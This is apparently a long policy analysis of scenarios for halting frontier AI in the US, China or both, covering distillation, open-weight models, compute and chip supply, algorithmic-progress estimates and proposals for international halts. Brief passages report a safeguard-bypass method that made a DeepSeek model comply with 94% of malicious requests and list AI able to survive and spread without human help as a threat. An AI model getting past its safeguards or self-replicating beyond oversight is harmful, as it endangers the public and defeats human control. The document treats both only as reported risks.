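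Distillation is the form of diffusion that American companies complain about most. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, says that Chinese laboratories do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic sells the models in question and competes with the companies it accuses, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny the charge. If distillation matters as much as the American side claims, much of China's progress depends on continued American progress.

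The effect of an American halt would depend on what happened to existing American models. If they stayed on sale, Chinese developers could keep distilling them until their own models were as good. If American companies withdrew them and stopped every other form of diffusion, China would have to close the whole gap by itself. Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 20 months if the diffusion term is removed and his other original values are kept. A complete cut-off is unrealistic, since researchers change jobs and published methods can't be withdrawn, but partial measures could add several months to an American lead.

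### If China stopped

If China stopped and the United States continued, the frontier would barely slow down, because American models set it. When DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, it was cheaper than similar American models, and its weights were open, so American developers could study it and borrow from it. It is hard to say how much faster this has made them. Gan's equation leaves out this effect because diffusion in it only flows from the leader to the follower, so a Chinese halt has no effect on the leader.

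If China stopped alone, the world would mainly lose its supply of strong open-weight models. According to a 2025 Stanford analysis summarised by The Decoder, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on a leaderboard of user preferences. The French company Mistral had the only non-Chinese open model in the top 25. Alibaba's Qwen family has had nearly a billion downloads in three years, more than any other, according to the South China Morning Post. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, Chinese companies supplied all top five models at one point in mid-July.

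If China stopped alone, large American businesses would lose less than start-ups, universities and medium-sized firms, which use Chinese models because they are cheap and adaptable. Among American businesses that use the payments company Ramp and spend money on AI, only 6.1% were paying for services that host open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). American AI companies could also charge more if they had fewer cheap competitors.

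If China stopped, people who had downloaded the weights of its open models could keep using and modifying them, so the models would fall behind gradually as closed ones improved. Other countries could replace some of the supply, and OpenAI has shown that American companies can make open models too. But its gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored lower on Epoch AI's index than an open Qwen model from the month before (139.6 versus 145.3). American companies mostly keep their best models closed, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to do the same. If so, the supply of open models might shrink even if China never stopped.

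Some people would see the loss of these models as good for safety, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models, according to Anthropic's paper. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect models and find their flaws. Both points can be true, but outsiders who find a flaw can't fix the copies others have already downloaded.

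### Whether stopping would hand China the lead

The usual objection to an American pause is that China would develop advanced AI first. This assumes that China would continue, that it would overtake the United States before the pause ended, and that this would be worse than if the United States had never paused. Anthropic's paper defends the last assumption, arguing that the Chinese government would use advanced AI for surveillance, repression and military advantage, and that a close race would discourage both sides from taking precautions. The paper also argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

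Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the United States can slow down somewhat, but says the size of its lead sets the limit and that a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In Gan's model, a six-month lead gives a halted leader up to 12 months of room, which suggests that Amodei's limit is too strict in that case. On that view, the objection applies to a long or indefinite halt by the United States alone, but not to a pause of a few months.

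Even a short pause shrinks the leader's lead. In the example with a gap of 100 points, a six-month halt cuts the gap to 31. The leader can restart and still be ahead, but it cannot pause for another six months a month later and keep its lead. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk, which makes the leader's own development safer, can raise the chance of a catastrophe worldwide if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most at high levels of capability, when a follower with worse safety practices can catch up.

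A well-timed pause looks much better in the same model. Gan calculates that if the leader alone paused for 12 months and continued its safety research, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29%. A pause by both countries would lower it only slightly further, to 27%. These figures should not carry much weight, because Gan assumes that the starting risk is very high and that the first country to reach the most advanced stage removes the danger for both. But they show that a leader might gain a lot by using its lead to pause, even without an agreement with its rival.

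American officials may never think their lead over China is large enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, describes a visit to Washington where several people told her that stricter controls on China would make a slowdown more comfortable. When she asked how far ahead the United States would need to be, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing is partly psychological, since people keep describing China as about to catch up even when tests show it months behind. She also points out that one way to widen the lead is to advance American AI faster, including by having AI improve itself, which would speed up the progress that supporters of pacing want to slow. Her criticism is persuasive against anyone who asks for a larger lead without saying how large, but less so against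 Amodei's position, which at least ties the length of a slowdown to the size of the lead.

The objection also depends on what China would do. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that "the Chinese won't pause" was an American prediction. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, also judges that Beijing has shown no sign of wanting to slow down, but quotes no Chinese official refusing to. Beijing's public statements emphasise growth and openness. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged countries to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. He also launched an international AI organisation with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, and promised 5,000 training places for developing countries.

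Chinese officials have also warned about the dangers of AI, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI safety. These positions suggest that China might negotiate a slowdown, but they give little reason to expect it to stop just because the United States had. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it would have an incentive to use a US pause to catch up.

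## If both stopped and other countries went on

Poleg added up the estimates in Epoch AI's database in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. The two countries released 73 leading models in 2024, and the rest of the world released 13, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. If both countries stopped, everyone else would start a long way behind, but catching up would be easier because the best American models would stop improving.

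### The candidates

Europe has the most resources for continuing AI development. France has Mistral, the strongest AI developer outside the two powers, and the Netherlands has ASML. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the continent's share of world AI compute at roughly 5% and projects about 2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. At 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that would power about 1.2 million chips, about forty times the 29,000 needed to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. But those chips belong to many owners, who mostly use them for other things.

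Several other countries have announced enormous data centres. The table gives the projects of at least a gigawatt that Europe 2031 lists.

| Country | Announced projects of 1 GW or more | Other strengths |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | Energy and state money |
| India | 5 GW | Large pool of engineers |
| South Korea | 4 GW | High-bandwidth memory; 5 of the notable models of 2025 |
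| Canada | 3.6 GW | AI researchers; the developer Cohere |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | Energy and state money |
| Japan | None, but some of several hundred megawatts | Chipmaking tools |
| United Kingdom | None, but at least one above 500 megawatts by 2031 | AI researchers |

One gigawatt would power about 590,000 H100-equivalents, enough for twenty such runs at once. So any country in the table could host frontier training if it built what it has announced and filled the buildings with chips. But most would need American chips and someone able to train a frontier model on them.

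The Gulf states are mainly offering to host other people's projects. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes them as using energy and capital to attract developers. Britain is the third-largest player in AI according to The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026), but its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Canada's Cohere builds its models from scratch, though its Command A models are small enough to run on two chips. Its chief executive says the company has "no external dependencies other than chips", according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026), but frontier training depends heavily on chips.

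### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026. It trained the model over roughly two months on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 26 times as many chips.

If each Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, roughly its advantage in rated performance, Mistral had the equivalent of 9,500 H100s. At 40% utilisation for 60 days, its chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than a third of what Epoch AI tentatively estimates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than a year earlier.

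Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is about the same size as Large 4 and scored 46. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, also scored 38, at about a sixteenth of the cost per task. If the best Chinese models are six or seven months behind the American frontier, Mistral is further behind.

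The model does better in some specialised areas. It scored 82% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, which Mistral calls the highest of any model, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about zero because they refused many of the tasks. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that, in Mistral's early results, the model also tripled GPT-6 Astra's score on a test of legal work but trailed it in coding. A model like this can be useful to customers, but it is not at the frontier.

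Money is part of the reason. Mistral has just raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion), which it calls the largest equity round by a European technology company. Before that, it had raised at least $3.9 billion in nine rounds, including $830 million of debt for data centres, according to VentureBeat. The new round would not pay for one leading compute cluster, which was projected to cost $5.7 billion in 2026.

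### The case for pooling

That projection comes from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which argues that middle powers could build competitive frontier models by sharing the cost, though none of them could afford to alone. Several of the authors work at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They argue that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users but the cost of training it does not, so ten countries could train one model together for the same total that each would have spent training its own.

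Researchers project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028. They warn that these numbers are unreliable, and Dario Amodei expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026. A group of rich countries could still pay such sums. If the two powers stopped, the group would not need to match the spending planned for 2028. It would only need to match the models that existed when the halt began, which would get cheaper as methods improved.

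The other six G7 countries appear to have much less computing power than the United States or China. Epoch AI's October 2025 count of large clusters included 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together, about as much as Huawei's data centre at Horinger alone has now. The count covers less than a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total, but the missing chips are unlikely to explain a ratio of almost 14 to 1 between the United States and the other six.

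The proposal relies on new public data centres to close some of this gap. It projected five European "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. One site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. According to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, the European Union now plans seven, wants to raise €30 billion for them, largely from private investors, and gave bidders until 12 November 2026 to apply. All seven seem unlikely to be running in 2027.

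Some countries have begun to pool their computing power. In October, Canada joined the European programme that buys and shares supercomputers, so Canadian researchers and companies can apply for time on Jupiter in Germany (BetaKit, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Jupiter has 24,000 chips. If each matched an H100, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole machine for four months, and the scientists who use it for other work would object.

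Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The advantage is smaller than that suggests, because the count includes a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* says the two powers have nearly 70% of the top researchers. Both figures can be right, because the first counts people by origin as well as workplace. Abecassis and colleagues hope that good salaries and an inspiring project would "call home" many of these people. A halt would make some of that recruiting easier, since researchers in San Francisco or Beijing could no longer do frontier work there.

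The other countries might not work together reliably. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that willing governments plausibly have the energy, talent and money for a joint project, and perhaps even the semiconductors. But he expects Washington to pressure members one at a time, for instance by offering Britain data centres and exemptions from export controls. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, which leaves the European Union, Canada and Australia as the likely core.

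All three have recently asked for controls on frontier AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that the EU and 20 countries, including Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a statement calling for them. Britain did not sign. The statement does not commit anyone to stopping, and a government can want both controls and its own frontier model. Still, if the two powers stopped, several of the countries best placed to continue might prefer to stop too.

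### Whose chips they are

A data centre in Frankfurt or Mumbai may belong to an American company. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies that run cloud data centres in India, and the first three also operate in Singapore. The US government can give such companies orders, so it matters a great deal how much of the AI compute outside the two powers belongs to them.

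American companies probably own a large share of the AI compute outside the United States and China. Five of them own 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, and the United States hosts 72%, some of which belongs to other owners, such as SpaceX. If those other owners' chips in the United States make up 10% of the world's total, the five companies have 62% there and the other 9% abroad. Only about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside both the United States and China, so the five would own half of it. This is a rough estimate, because the 10% is a guess and the figures for ownership and location cover slightly different periods.

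The US government can withdraw access suddenly, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Its concern was domestic cybersecurity, and it chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. Leicht says the administration did not seriously consider the effect on allies. The controls blocked a model rather than chips, but a government that wanted a halt to work would have far more reason to cut off rented computing power.

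Abecassis and colleagues advise the partnership to use as little foreign-owned compute as possible, because the owner could tamper with models or cut off access. They acknowledge in their notes that access to computing power means American-made chips "in practice", and that their plans for new data centres assume such chips remain on sale. Their case is therefore much stronger if the United States only stops training models than if it also stops selling chips.

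### If chips stayed on sale

If both powers banned frontier training at home but let their companies keep selling chips and renting out data centres, other countries could carry on fairly easily. Mistral has planned a site with 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s by the same conversion. Without help from any government, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP there in about 64 days, which would use more compute than GPT-5's training did.

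There would be plenty of chips to buy, since 1% of Nvidia's projected output for 2026 is eight times what the run requires. American laboratories might be the most eager buyers. If the ban applied only to training in the United States, they could move their projects, methods and staff to the Gulf, so the ban would relocate their work more than stop it.

Without the American laboratories, progress would be much slower. Europe has 5% of world compute, about 0.07 of the American share. The square root of 0.07 is 0.26, so as a rough estimate from Gan's square-root rule, Europe's own research would run at about a quarter of the American speed if it pooled everything and its researchers were as productive as American ones.

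Europeans could also download the best Chinese open-weight models and start from those instead of Large 4. If those models are six and a half months behind the halted frontier, and diffusion has supplied the rest of Europe's speed until now, Gan's equation gives about 12 months to catch up. If Europeans started a year behind, they would need about 22 months. Progress would then continue at about a quarter of the old American speed, or about a fifth if American companies withheld half of the chips in Europe. New chip purchases would gradually raise that speed.

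These estimates are probably optimistic, since Europe has never pooled its chips on anything like this scale and Mistral may be falling behind. But they suggest that a ban on training in two countries, with chips still on sale, would delay progress at the frontier by a year or two and then slow it.

### If the two powers also cut off supplies

If the United States and China also stopped supplying chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud access, other countries would have only what they already owned. Europe might have 600,000 H100-equivalents, if American companies own half of the 1.2 million there. That would still be enough for twenty training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, if governments could gather the chips into large clusters. Large training runs could continue for years, but they could not keep growing as they have so far.

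China would have to enforce the cut-off as strictly as the United States, because a few per cent of Huawei's projected output for 2026 would be enough to supply another frontier project.

How long the installed chips would remain useful depends on how fast they break and how fast better ones replace them. The evidence on both is poor. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, as "approaching the end of life", which suggests that the industry regards a chip as old after about four years. But the H100 is becoming obsolete only relative to newer chips. One that still works in 2030 will be as fast as it is today, so a country that can't buy anything better would have no reason to discard it.

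Chip failure is a more serious limit, and its effect can only be estimated by trying several failure rates. If 10% of the surviving chips fail each year, half are left after six and a half years. Europe's 600,000 would fall to about 210,000 after a decade, still enough for seven large runs at a time. If 20% fail each year, half are gone in about three years and 64,000 remain after ten, enough for two runs. Mistral's planned site alone would drop below 29,000 H100-equivalents after about four years at the lower rate and two at the higher, and its runs would then take longer than a hundred days.

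The stock would also be young at the start. A reasonable guess is that it would stay commercially useful for about four years and that a determined government could use it for training for up to ten, though a shortage of spare parts could shorten either period.

Better methods would offset some of the losses. If 10% of chips fail each year, an efficiency gain of just over 11% a year keeps effective compute constant, and anything faster makes it grow. So non-signatories would not necessarily become less capable after a cut-off, but they would depend on algorithmic progress, which their researchers would have to achieve with fewer chips for experiments each year.

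### How non-signatories could undermine a halt

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation, has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and has tried to answer the objection that other countries would continue. The objection is serious for MIRI because it regards superintelligence built with present methods as likely to cause human extinction, so one reckless project anywhere could be catastrophic even if everyone else stopped.

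It predicts that countries outside the agreement would cause problems well before any of them reached superintelligence. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful moving to one of these countries could make a large difference. A member could also secretly send its own research there. Companies free of safety rules could undercut companies that have to follow them, and the companies losing business would then lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement or leave it. Outsiders could also improve chips and algorithms until dangerous training needed fewer chips than inspectors were looking for. Monitoring even a harmless outsider costs money, and the earliest members would pay most of it.

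MIRI proposes rewarding countries that join the agreement and penalising those that don't. Members would share computing power for beneficial uses, deny outsiders access to chips and ban imports of their AI services. They would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere in the world, and would pay former AI developers to do safer research. If a country still moved towards superintelligence, members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or destroying its hardware.

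One apparent weakness of the restrictions on researchers is that they bind only member countries and their citizens. Most elite researchers have ties to other countries, according to Abecassis and colleagues' count. A French researcher who left OpenAI for Paris would be hard to stop if France had not joined. Paying researchers to do something else would help, but only with those who wanted to stop.

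MIRI compares outsiders to North Korea and Iran, which have faced sanctions and, in Iran's case, sabotage. North Korea is an awkward example because it built nuclear weapons anyway. The countries that could develop frontier AI are also very different from these two. Sabotaging a data centre in France or India, which both have nuclear weapons, would be extremely dangerous. But these countries trade heavily with one or both of the powers, so economic pressure might work much better on them than it did on North Korea. MIRI is right to call it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, because waiting for chips to wear out works much better against a country with 20,000 than against one with 600,000.

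Keeping new chips from outsiders would depend most on countries other than the two powers. The United States can stop Nvidia's sales by itself, but other designers could have chips made in the same factories. Cooperation from Taiwan and South Korea would matter immediately, because they make the processors and most of the memory. Cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan would take longer to matter, because an outsider would need several years to build new factories with their machines. MIRI lists Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean companies among the bottlenecks but leaves out Japan's toolmakers. If these four countries stayed out of the halt, they would together have most of a chip supply chain, though they would still need American tools and Chinese minerals. Outsiders could then replace old chips as they failed, so waiting for the chips to wear out would not stop their AI development.

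MIRI's other measures depend less on those four. Without any of them, the United States and China could still ban imports of foreign AI services, bar outsiders from their companies' cloud services and gather intelligence.

The United States already has a forum for some of these countries. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, as do India, Britain, the EU and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The article does not list Taiwan as a member. The group exists to help its members build more AI, and the American official in charge has told governments not to approach the technology "primarily through the lens of restriction". The United States would have to ask these same partners to restrict AI instead.

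## What research could continue on small budgets

If those partners agreed and large training runs ended everywhere, researchers would still have existing models, published methods and many small clusters. Their options would depend on the compute limit. For example, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run would allow about 290 H100s to train for a hundred days, at the utilisation assumed earlier. A well-funded university or a small company could manage that. But by Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong open-weight model from September 2025, took nearly four times as much compute, so nobody could have trained it from scratch under that ceiling.

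### What existing models would allow

The open-weight models that people had already downloaded would be the most useful resource left. The weights of the largest take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single drive. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), running a frontier model takes only a few chips, while training one takes 10,000 or 100,000. Since the best open models are about six or seven months behind the best closed ones, the public would keep models fairly close to the frontier.

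The cheapest way to improve such a model is fine-tuning, which means training it a little more on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training, the work developers do on a model after pre-training, its first and largest stage of training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho cites a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues in which individual post-training techniques usually matched the improvement that 5 to 30 times more training compute would have brought.

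Models also do better when they work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and a colleague estimate that, on science and mathematics tests, this helped early reasoning models about as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have. However, it makes each use of the model cost more. A model must also learn to reason well, usually through reinforcement learning, and the newest of these training runs are large. If a ban covered them, small developers would have the reasoning ability that open models had already learned, plus whatever they could add with smaller runs.

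Distillation can make training much cheaper. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a newer example of a small model overtaking a large one, though it doesn't separate the causes of the improvement. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, a model seven and a half months older, and outperformed it. About 225 H100s could complete the newer model's training run in a hundred days. However, the newer model costs more to use because it writes much longer answers.

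Small developers would find it harder to build a strong model from scratch, but doing so takes much less computing than it used to. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. A cluster of 1,000 chips could provide 2.8 million chip-hours in about four months. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

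None of these methods can easily replace a large training run for building a model more capable than any that exists. Distillation needs a teacher model, so it makes an existing capability cheaper without creating a new one. A developer with a small budget could train a better model from scratch only if training methods became far more efficient.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

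One way to estimate the annual rate of algorithmic progress is to pick a test score, find the least compute any model had needed to reach it by each date, and measure how quickly that minimum falls. Scher did this for a range of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The minimum fell by a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60×.

The other way is to fit an equation such as

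capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. Researchers estimate k from families of models that share methods but differ in size. They then use k to work out b for other models and see how b rises over time. If b rises in a year by as much as ten times more compute would have added, methods have become ten times as efficient. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got 6× a year this way, within a range from 2× to 50×. The range is wide largely because k is uncertain: according to Scher, they estimated it from only 12 of Meta's Llama models. When they tried the simpler method, their results ran from 2× to 400× with a median of about 10×, and they called it unreliable.

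The most widely used estimate, 3× a year, comes from a 2024 study that Ho also led and covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Scher's data include post-training and come from the years when reasoning models appeared, so one would expect a higher rate. His figures also measure catch-up, or how little compute developers need to reach a level that someone has already reached. Developers who are catching up can distil the leader's model or train on data it generates, and they know that the goal is possible. Catch-up is different from how much further the leader could get with the same compute, which is harder to measure because nobody trains a huge model with old methods for comparison.

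The 60× figure also depends heavily on a few models. At one of Scher's nine weighted levels, the compute required seems to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the average drops from about 57× to 25×. The steep fall begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less, though Scher points out that methods had not improved tenfold in that week. The fall at that level is still very steep without Grok 3. Scher's median of 16× barely depends on such cases, so it is more reliable than the average.

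Scher's own overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×. Ho's is 10×, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×, though he says his guess might change from one day to the next. The price of running open-weight models gives a lower figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test fell 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

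These differences matter a great deal for a limit on training. Take a capability that requires 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. For it to fit under a ceiling of 10^24, methods must become 500 times as efficient, which takes

years = ln(500) ÷ ln(annual rate).

| Annual rate | Source of the rate | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | The 2024 pre-training study | 5.7 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.5 |
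| 10× | Ho's overall guess | 2.7 |
| 16× | Scher's median | 2.2 |
| 60× | Scher's weighted average | 1.5 |

In hardware terms, the requirement would fall from about 145,000 H100s for a hundred days to about 290.

The calculation applies to a capability that already exists. At 3× a year, developers who started from scratch under the ceiling would need 5.7 years to match the models that existed when the large runs stopped. For most of that time, the best models would probably be the old large ones, improved by fine-tuning and longer reasoning.

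### Whether those rates would survive a stop

All these rates were measured while budgets were growing rapidly. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If better methods help mainly in larger runs, these rates would fall once the runs stopped growing.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000× gain that the 2024 study found between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements, and found that most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made a model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate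 gains would have given 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other things they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76×, still nearly 300 times less than the gain they were trying to explain.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that needed more compute. Extending the two curves to a typical large budget of 2023 put the Transformer's advantage at 352×. Another 3.7× came from the "Chinchilla" rule, which changed how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Smaller contributions from everything else brought the total to 3,360×. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

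Suppose, as Gundlach and colleagues do, that a developer uses the same modern recipe every year but spends more on it each time. Its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, which falls further behind in larger runs, but doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. This kind of progress involves no new inventions and would end immediately if budgets stopped growing, although developers would keep the gains they already had.

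Progress at small scale seems much slower. Spread over 11 years, the 76× total is about 1.5× a year. Patel and Han (2026) found nearly the same rate with a different experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different pairings of recipe and dataset. Their largest training run used 10^19 FLOP, or about seven hours on one H100. Recipes and data together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year. At that rate, the fall from 5 × 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would take almost 14 years. Neither study measured gains from post-training, so the rate for finished models would be higher.

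Researchers limited to small runs might also fail to recognise a good idea. Sanderson and colleagues tested several methods on small models. The methods they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×, while those they expected to need scale made the smallest models worse, though this disadvantage disappeared as the models grew. A laboratory that could run only the smallest tests would probably have discarded the second group. Conversely, many ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

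### The case that research would continue

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues depend on extrapolating from LSTM runs of less than 10^17 FLOP to budgets about 100,000 times larger. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Ho finds the explanation plausible but doubts that it is complete. He thinks better data more easily explains why models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

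*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether extra compute has increased capability more in recent periods than it did in 2022 and 2023. All the estimates suggested that it has, but none was statistically significant. This result is only a weak objection to Gundlach and colleagues, because the biggest change they identify, the move to Transformers, happened years earlier. But it leaves open the possibility that recent improvements work about as well on small budgets as on large ones.

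Better data may be the easiest improvement to keep making. In Patel and Han's experiment, data accounted for a 12-fold gain over six years and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. Researchers can test a new way of filtering text on a small model, and small models may benefit most because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. But most of the experiment's datasets were selected from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to the gains from selecting more carefully.

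*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on how much compute research needs. Barnett listed 36 innovations that developers used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimated the compute used in the experiments in each original paper. Researchers could have made half of them with eight H100s, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. He concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

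His list includes the Transformer. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips, and a single H100 could repeat all their experiments in little more than a day. So a method that owes most of its value to scale can still take little compute to discover. It helped that the Transformer already did well in those experiments. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it was 20 to 50 times as efficient as its rivals at translation.

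Barnett's count probably makes small-budget research look easier than it is. It leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work of checking whether an idea still helps in a large model. It also weights every innovation equally, although a few account for most of the gain. The compute needed has also been rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a substantial amount. If that continues, the typical innovation in this group will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and compute limits near that level would start to rule many of them out. But researchers with fewer chips would presumably use them more carefully and look for ideas that need less compute.

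A reasonable guess is that pre-training would become 1.5 to 3 times as efficient each year after a stop, unless AI systems took over much of the research. At that rate, a capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training today would take 10^24 FLOP after roughly 6 to 15 years. Developers might get there much sooner by distilling the capability from a model trained before the stop, but they could not do this for capabilities that those models lack.

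### Which developments would be hard to reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could make a later halt to AI development infeasible and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He assumes that governments would enforce a halt by limiting training compute and monitoring large clusters, which these developments would undermine. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants such a halt.

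| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI or much longer reasoning at run time; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive and spread without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
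| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm, help build such a model, or be modified to do either. The ratings are his own judgements, but the reasons for the first group are strong. People can't unlearn a published method. Developers make many copies of a model during training, and they have no reliable way to prove to another country that they have deleted them all. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch the chips that could run it as well as those that could train it. He thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using the model if its weights were public and a small cluster could run it.

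Training spread across many sites would weaken the halt in a different way. If developers could combine small clusters over ordinary networks, they might carry out a large training run at sites that inspectors had no reason to visit. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would cost more and be more intrusive.

Barnett cites rates of 3× to 60× a year for algorithmic progress and says a halt of more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. The slower progress measured in small experiments suggests that a compute limit could work for years without limits on research, as long as nobody had already built a dangerous model. If somebody had, distillation might let small clusters reproduce its abilities much sooner. Barnett can't say how close anyone is to building such a model, because nobody knows what a model will be able to do before training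 it. He therefore advises governments to start tracking chips and monitoring AI capabilities now.

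## If outside money stopped flowing to AI companies

A loss of funding could also slow frontier AI, which gets its money from three groups. Investors and lenders fund AI companies in the hope of a return. Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft use profits from their other businesses to build data centres, which AI companies rent. Customers pay to use the models.

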